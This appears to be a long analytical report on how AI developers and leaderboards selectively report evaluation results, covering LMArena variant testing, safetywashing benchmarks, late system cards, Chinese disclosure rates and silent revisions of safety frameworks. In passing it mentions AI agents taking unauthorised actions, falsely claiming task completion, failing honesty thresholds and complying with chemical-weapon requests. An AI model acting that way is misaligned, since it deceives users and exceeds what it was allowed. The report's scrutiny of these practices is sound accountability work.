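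The reply also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of the leaderboard, giving 40.9% for open models. Most of that gap comes from different definitions. The team's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and its separate 29.7% covers models with public weights but more restrictive licences.

### Fresh votes and the policy now in force

The Arena's main remedy is to keep collecting votes after release. The new votes played no part in selecting the model, so the luck in its score fades as they accumulate. This is like testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, except that the Arena may keep the old votes. If 3,000 old votes had inflated a score by 13 points, adding 2,000 new ones would leave about eight points of inflation. Discarding the old votes would remove the inflation at once. The Arena is able to do this, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it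 recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 from votes cast since the start of that month.

In its reply, the Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September applies the label, now "preliminary", more widely, to every model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases. But it is vaguer about when the label comes off, requiring only "enough" fresh votes. It also explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants.

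By April 2026, the Arena had also added a safeguard against a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can have a score published shortly before a model's release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

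In late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed developers to test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing was complete. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A private score needs at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance before any fresh votes arrive.

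The policy does not require the Arena to publish the scores of unreleased variants, which Singh and colleagues had proposed, or to say how many variants a developer tried. Willison had asked for both to appear in a footnote to the top model's score. The closest public figure is Arena's own total of more than 300 pre-release tests by May 2025, compared with more than 400 evaluations of public models. Without a count for each model, readers cannot tell whether a preliminary score is the only one its developer saw or the best of 27.

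In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of having completed a task. It uses sessions in which the models work as agents for real users. The policy on private variants makes no exception for this index, so developers may be able to choose among private scores for behaviour as well as popularity.

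## Which tests developers choose to publish

A developer that publishes one honest score for each test it mentions can still choose which tests to mention. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the previous one, and its developer runs ten independent tests on which chance is equally likely to push the score up or down. At least three of the ten scores will rise about 95% of the time, so the developer can nearly always publish three scores that improved. The developer doesn't need luck with some safety tests, because their scores tend to rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

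### What launch announcements include

Launch announcements are the reports that most customers and journalists see first. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, mentioned in their announcements during 2025. The study found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. A customer comparing two new models would often find few tests that both developers had reported.

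Baack and colleagues write that "not a single benchmark" in their data addresses bias, potential harms or safety. For example, no announcement included a benchmark for resistance to planted instructions. However, their classification includes two benchmarks on health questions, which they describe as covering accuracy and safety, and three on whether a model follows a set of rules when using tools. Counting all five as safety tests would raise the share from zero to about 2%.

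One of the most popular benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, comes from safety research. Its creators wanted to use its difficult science questions to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers now cite scores on it as evidence of a model's knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues point out that a high score could equally be a warning that people may struggle to check the model's answers.

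The team left out system cards, where developers put most of their safety results. Its finding therefore shows how developers advertise their models, but little about how much safety testing they publish elsewhere. A developer that leaves all safety scores, good or bad, out of its announcements is not reporting selectively.

Developers also have innocent reasons for choosing different benchmarks. An image generator and a coding assistant need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases. Outsiders could run the missing tests to find out whether developers also left out those on which their models did badly. The weights of 104 of the 139 releases are public, so anyone with enough computing power could do this for most of the sample. A fair comparison would use only tests that rivals had published for the same kind of product. If models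 consistently ranked lower on the omitted tests than on the published ones, product differences would be a poor explanation for the omissions.

Some developers also build the tests they cite. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that a developer created, alone or with others, and then used on its own models. OpenAI created ten of them. A developer may build a test because no good one exists, but the developer also chooses the questions. Outsiders could look for bias by checking whether the developer's models rank higher on its own tests than on other people's tests of the same skill.

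### Reporting on bias and environmental costs

For their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues examined documents including system cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases. They compared the 186 developer reports with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

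Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. The comparison is probably unfair to developers, because the gap reflects how the team found its sources as well as how openly developers report. The team found the outside sources by searching specifically for evaluations of these topics, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias in language models is bound to contain a bias evaluation, whereas a developer's general report gets a zero for every topic it skips.

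Comparing successive reports by the same developer avoids this problem. The scores for Meta's releases show a clear change in 2024:

| Meta release | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (May 2022) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
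| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Meta's environmental score dipped once and recovered. If the company had cut back on documentation in general, that score should have stayed low too, so the decline in its reporting on bias and sensitive content probably has a more specific cause.

Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.75 in early 2023 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. But the first two averages cover only four models each, and the mix of organisations changes from quarter to quarter. Academic groups averaged 1.5 and companies 0.57, so a growing share of commercial models could lower the overall average without any developer reporting less.

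Google's scores differ between its product lines. All four Gemini models in the study, which Google keeps closed, scored 0 on environmental costs. The first three versions of Gemma, whose weights are public, scored 2, 2 and 1. Gemini's bias scores fell from 2 and 3 for versions 1.0 and 1.5 to 0 and 1 for versions 2.0 and 2.5. The environmental gap is harder to explain by differences between the products, because training any large model uses energy, whereas different products might call for different bias tests.

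The scores are somewhat noisy. Google's Flan-T5 XL and Flan-T5 XXL are two sizes of the same model, released in the same month, yet one scored 0 on bias and the other 3. Individual researchers did the scoring, with spot checks but no formal measure of how well they agreed. A change between two releases may therefore mean little. Meta's three high scores followed by four low ones are harder to explain as scoring error.

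Meta may have had good reasons to report less on bias. Bias depends heavily on context, and developers complain that they lack good tests for it. Safety teams may also have moved on to newer risks, such as help with biological weapons, which the study mostly leaves out. But an interviewee at an unnamed company said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". The scores do not show why Meta reported less, because they measure how much detail a developer gave, regardless of whether the results were good.

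Outside tests could help explain why Meta's reporting became vaguer, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 are among the models that outsiders have evaluated most. If Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2 on the same bias tests, the vaguer reporting would look selective. If it did as well or better, Meta would have had little reason to hide the results, and a shortage of staff or interest would be the more likely explanation.

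### Safety tests that improve with capability

When a safety test mostly measures general ability, a developer can expect its next model to score better without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such tests are. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged them in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then found the weighted combination of columns on which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the score for model i is

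capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Llama 3 70B, a large model, scored 4.58, while the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The team then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 100% if the order is identical, −100% if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

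If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of ρ (written as a fraction) can be converted into the chance that the more capable of two randomly chosen models also has the better safety score:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))/π.

The table applies this formula to some of the team's correlations.

| Benchmark | What earns a good safety score | Correlation with capability | Chance that the more capable model scores better |
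|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 81% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions about social groups when the text contains the answer | 76.8% | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 60% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4% | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | 26% |
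| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% | 15% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could expect a higher score just from training a bigger model. A developer that published results from only the first three tests in the table would probably report progress with most new models, while one that published only the last two would usually report decline. A developer could choose which set to publish before testing the new model.

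Ren and colleagues give one example of a developer presenting such a test as evidence of safety. Google DeepMind reported the disambiguated version of BBQ, which asks about members of different social groups, as a safety metric. In that version, the text contains the answer, so it largely tests reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included it for comparison with the ambiguous version, in which the text does not say who did what, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. On the ambiguous version, the correlation with capability was −37.3%. Ren and colleagues call Google's choice a mistake and offer no evidence that it was deliberate.

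The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of this is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It can be split into two parts, each averaged over the model's levels of confidence:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 80% sure and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, but scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with Brier scores, but 20.1% with a measure based on the first part alone. A developer that reported only Brier scores could therefore claim that its new model was better calibrated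 when it was only more accurate.

A test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something useful, since people benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept that truthfulness can improve with capability, but they object to presenting the improvement as progress on safety in particular, because the same gain in capability also brings more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers may also use familiar tests because readers can compare the results with those of older models. Readers can help judge a developer's motives by checking whether it gives equal prominence to tests on which more capable models tend to do worse.

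### What later work found

The correlations in *Safetywashing* are for models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change as models and training methods do. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and found that the link with capability depends on the metric. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether they are safe. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, while the share of safe records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16.

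F1 can also reward a model that doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Of 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out, but the second-worst on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions. GPT-4.1 nano came first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. Meta and OpenAI could each have truthfully presented its model as the safest of the 18 by citing only the test on which it came first.

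A model may also score well on AgentHarm because it is weak. The score counts how many steps of a harmful task a model completes, so it does not distinguish refusing a task from trying and failing. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the weakest of the 18 models on science questions, so it may have tried some of the harmful tasks and failed. But weakness does not guarantee a good score, since Mixtral 8x22B was almost as weak on science questions and shared last place on AgentHarm.

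Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who ran each model once per benchmark, and they describe their analyses as exploratory. Among the first seven models they tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A chart comparing a new model with a handful of rivals can therefore show a striking pattern by chance, and a developer that also picks the rivals has even more chances to find one.

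### Tests that disappear between releases

A developer that stops reporting a safety test has already shown that it can run the test, so inability is a weaker excuse than for a test it never used. But neither study of developers' reports tracks individual safety tests from one system card to the next. Baack and colleagues cover only one year and leave out system cards. Reuel and colleagues score whole topics, so a developer could replace one bias test with a more flattering one and keep the same score. Their scores for Meta show that its reporting on bias became less detailed, but not which tests it dropped or how its newer models would have done on them.

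If a developer dropped a test because every model now passes it, the last published score should be close to the maximum, and other models should be scoring about as high. If the last score was middling, or scores were falling, the decision to drop the test needs another explanation.

New risks are another good reason to change tests, and developers do update their capability tests. Baack and colleagues found that mathematics and coding benchmarks became less common in announcements during 2025, while developers quickly adopted benchmarks of how well agents plan and use tools. Yet no announcement included a benchmark for planted instructions, which become more dangerous when a model reads outside material and acts on it. Developers can report such tests in system cards, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that drops an old safety test to make room for newer risks should publish the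 new tests in the same card, including some on which its models do badly.

A developer may also drop a test because it is flawed. Readers can check this reason by looking at how the developer treats flawed capability tests. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular capability benchmark. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues recorded came after that report. Developers may not have known about the errors, or may have valued using the same test as everyone else. But a developer that keeps citing a flawed capability test while dropping a safety test for similar flaws applies a double standard.

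Tests can also drift towards flattering results without anyone planning it. Ren and colleagues describe how early papers on whether image-recognition systems could cope with corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general capability. Later papers used metrics more closely tied to capability, which made it easier to present general progress as progress on robustness. There is no sign that anyone was hiding a bad result.

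With enough dropped tests, outsiders could look for a pattern in the results. Suppose a developer has dropped 12 tests, and its last published score was worse than the previous one on ten of them. If worsening and improving tests were equally common and equally likely to be dropped, at least ten of the 12 would be worsening ones only about 2% of the time. But scores on dangerous-capability tests tend to worsen as models improve, so outsiders should compare the dropped tests with tests of the same kind that the developer kept.

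Even this would miss a test that a developer dropped before publishing because the new model scored badly on it. If both the test and the model are public, outsiders can run the test themselves. If the test is private, or the developer tested a version that it never released, only the developer can supply the score.

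## What developers promised to publish and what they published

Outsiders cannot normally tell that a result is missing, but they can see whether a promised report appeared. Leading developers promised such reports at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets of commitments are voluntary and loose enough that a developer can publish late, or publish little, without clearly breaking them.

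### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to agree to the White House commitments, according to Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to publish a report for each significant new model they release to the public. The report should include "the safety evaluations conducted", the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

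Read literally, the promise covers every safety evaluation a company runs, so a company that ran ten and reported only the six with the best results would break it. But companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, and each company judges that for itself. The text also sets no deadline for the reports.

The promise applies only to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. It covers nearly every flagship model since July 2023 if the frontier means the best models of that month, but if the frontier moves forward with each new release, a company would not have to publish a report on a model that trails a rival's.

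The seven companies also signed the Seoul commitments, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), centres on safety frameworks. Under the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies without a published framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France.

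The Seoul signers promised less about individual models. They affirmed the practice of publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. They also promised "public transparency" on how they carry out the other commitments, which include assessing a model's risks before release and checking whether it has crossed a threshold, but the text does not explicitly require a report for each model, or any scores. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should then share the details with trusted parties such as its home government.

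Each signer also promised to tell the public if its approach to meeting the commitments changes, and to give its reasons.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says the report had still not appeared a week later. The White House promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet and as the leader on common benchmarks, which would put it in scope even if the bar for coverage rises as models improve.

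Google's statement rules out unfinished tests as an innocent explanation for the delay. The company had results when it released the model, but people began using the model before they could read the results. The spokesperson did not say why the report was late. Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

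Nolan and Kahn also mention that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after its release earlier that year. They give no explanation from OpenAI. It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise here, because a specialised research tool may not be more powerful "overall" than the models already on the market.

Both companies eventually published their cards. A July 2025 Fortune article, reposted by Today Headline, reported that they had released models before the accompanying cards. By the end of that year, the Future of Life Institute could list the weapons-related risks for which Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two late cards are too few to show whether worrying reports take longer to appear than reassuring ones, which would require comparing many releases.

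xAI's case is different because it released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report and no promise of one. The company did not reply when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on the model, but he gave no results.

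Hendrycks's remark is useful evidence because outsiders seldom learn that an unpublished test exists. If he was right, xAI had results on dangerous capabilities and released the model without publishing them. xAI had not made the White House promise, but it committed at Seoul to being transparent about how it assesses risk. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He works for a competitor, but he was right that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run or whether it had run them properly.

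None of this shows that Grok 4 did badly. Today Headline reports that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety results, which makes it less likely that xAI was reacting to a bad score on Grok 4. But the repeated omissions make xAI's breach of the Seoul commitment look worse than a single oversight would.

xAI appears to have published some results since. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reviewers complain that xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations have "gaping holes", with no data on whether its models can do AI research. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers must have been judging public material.

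### The record in 2026

The largest American developers now publish long cards for their flagship models, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra on launch day. Critics now complain about particular items that the cards leave out. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on "loss of control", where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Astra card does include related tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends on whether those tests amount to the assessment it had promised.

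Some signers have not published the safety framework they promised at Seoul. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one, so at least four of the first sixteen signers have not. A signer that no longer builds frontier models might reasonably say the commitment does not apply to it. That argument is harder to make for Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute ranks among nine leading AI companies and which had not published a framework by June 2026.

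The institute's grades also suggest that signing made little difference by itself. For sharing information, its panel gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. xAI and Z.ai got a D and Mistral a D−, although all three had signed at Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were not among the first signers, did no worse, with a D and a D−, even though signing was one of the ten criteria for the grade. The other nine include a company's stance on regulation, so the grade is a loose measure of how fully a company publishes its test results.

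### A count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a narrower measure. It looked for public safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The Indian Express reports these figures:

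| | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The numbers depend heavily on what is counted. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about, for example, harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to attack or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company tests its models. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this statement gives no results for any particular model.

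SemiAnalysis also did not apply a result for one model to other sizes or versions of it. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest, it counts as disclosing results for one release in eight, or 12.5%. This rule is defensible because a smaller version can behave differently, but it gives low rates to companies that release many small variants. SemiAnalysis warns against using the rates to rank companies, since companies name and divide their models differently.

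Including the 116 research models matters much less. Even if all 31 results belonged to the other 741 models, excluding the research models would raise the rate only to 4.2%.

Of the 31 releases with a result, 22 had none at launch, so when companies did publish, they usually did so after people could already use the model. This pattern does not depend on how many variants a company releases without results. SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

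Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the count measures public disclosure, not testing. Few of these companies had promised to publish more. Only Z.ai, of the nine, was among the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. The low rate is therefore evidence that most of the group disclosed little, but not that they broke promises.

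SemiAnalysis gave no figures for American developers, so its count cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less. The Indian Express says only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for "some major" launches. A fair comparison would also have to include all the small and specialised models that American companies release, and apply the same rule to each.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, covers a wider range of developers. According to Zhu, its findings show that transparency improved at first and then declined. The index checks whether developers disclose information about their models, including many kinds unrelated to safety. The decline is therefore consistent with developers publishing fewer safety results, but does not establish that they did.

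### Promises that change

Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Most of their detailed promises about testing are in safety frameworks, which they revise. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how often readers could learn what had changed from a developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

Zhu compared consecutive versions of the frameworks of seven developers, 12 pairs of versions in all, and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement that the company will do something, from "must" down to "may". Zhu treated a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. A material change then fell into one of three groups:

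- announced, if a reader of the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction
- partly announced, if the account mentions the commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance of the change
- silent, if the account does not identify the change even in general terms

The silent revision rate comes in a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

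lenient rate = silent / all material changes.

One of the traced changes was to the threshold at which Google DeepMind would consider a model dangerously good at AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to substantially accelerate progress from "historical rates". Google announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions but did not say that it had loosened this one, so Zhu coded the change as a partly announced weakening. It counts towards the strict rate but not the lenient one.

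The wording of version 3.0 is weaker than that of version 2.0. Under version 2.0, a model would have crossed the threshold if a test showed that it could speed up research. Read literally, version 3.0 requires that someone has already used the model that way, which a test before release can hardly show. Zhu instead emphasises the loss of the figure 2x, but that figure was only an example, and under the study's own rules, changing an example is not normally material.

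Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but later allowed release with sufficient safeguards. Meta stated the change in its changelog, so this weakening counts as announced. OpenAI once promised in its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. In the next version, OpenAI left outside evaluation to its own discretion and did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Zhu coded this change as silent.

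Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account from the company:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
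| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rates, which makes the industry look better. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. In one of these revisions, xAI dropped a rule that it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version refers to acceptance criteria without giving a number, so readers can no longer compare a MASK score with xAI's own limit.

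The lenient rate is much less certain than the strict one. Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. An earlier version of the coding gave a strict rate of 67% and a lenient rate of 53%. Further review moved many changes from silent to partly announced, which cut the lenient rate to 30% but barely affected the strict one. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

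No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu had also designed the rules and knew what the study was looking for. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on how well the company had announced it, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

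The study also found that 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these are included, these three kinds of change make up about 48% of all material changes.

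Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, so readers who relied on the companies' accounts would tend to think that the frameworks had held up better than they had. On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. This finding depends on the distinction between announced and partly announced changes, which the coders found hardest to agree on.

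Strengthenings were announced more clearly than weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If either were equally likely to be announced more clearly, strengthenings would come out ahead in at least seven of eight only about 3.5% of the time. However, some of the comparisons involve very few strengthenings. In Anthropic's revision from 2.2 to 3.0, the rates were 77% for 56 weakenings and 75% for four strengthenings. Anthropic's earlier revision was the one exception to the pattern. Google DeepMind's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 had the lowest silent revision rate in the table, but its account was among the most lopsided. The company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

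Zhu does not infer that companies were hiding anything. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures they worked on. The pattern fits selective reporting in its effect, because companies described changes differently depending on whether they were flattering, but it is weak evidence that they did so intentionally.

A company can also weaken a promise openly. At Seoul, the signers committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text contains no such condition. Anthropic explained its decision at length, and Zhu coded the change as announced. This met the promise to explain changes publicly,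 but not the original commitment.

The promise to explain changes requires companies to give reasons but not to list every commitment they altered, so a company could meet it with a general explanation that omits many changes. xAI did not meet even this standard, because it gave no reasons for any of its four revisions.

Anthropic sometimes also publishes a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Zhu examined one, for the revision from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not fully announce two of them. But Anthropic published no redline for the revision from 2.2 to 3.0, the largest in the study.

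Readers can compare the versions themselves only if they still have the old one. Zhu had to retrieve 14 of the study's documents from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions. In nine cases, a developer had changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version number, and two of those changes materially altered a commitment.

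## Test conditions and wording inside published reports

Developers that publish their promised reports on time still decide how to run each test and how to describe the result. They can switch safeguards on or off, give a model one attempt or ten, and mention a result in the summary or only deep in the report. Readers seldom see what the score would have been under other conditions. Most of the evidence about these choices therefore comes from outsiders who reran a test, or from reports in which a developer gave scores for the same test under several conditions.

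### Safeguards on or off

Pre-mitigation tests show what someone who got past a model's safeguards could do with it, and post-mitigation tests show how well the safeguards hold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared what developers had published from each kind of test.

OpenAI had reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and had published no post-mitigation results. Google had published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba had published basic post-mitigation tests of Qwen-2.5. Meta had published one vague sentence about Llama 3.1's effect on weapons risks, and DeepSeek had published nothing for R1. The article, dated July 2025, also says that OpenAI had yet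 to publish a system card for Deep Research. That card had already been out for months, so some of the comparison describes an earlier period.

To show what each kind of result leaves out, the team ran its own tests on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

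| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
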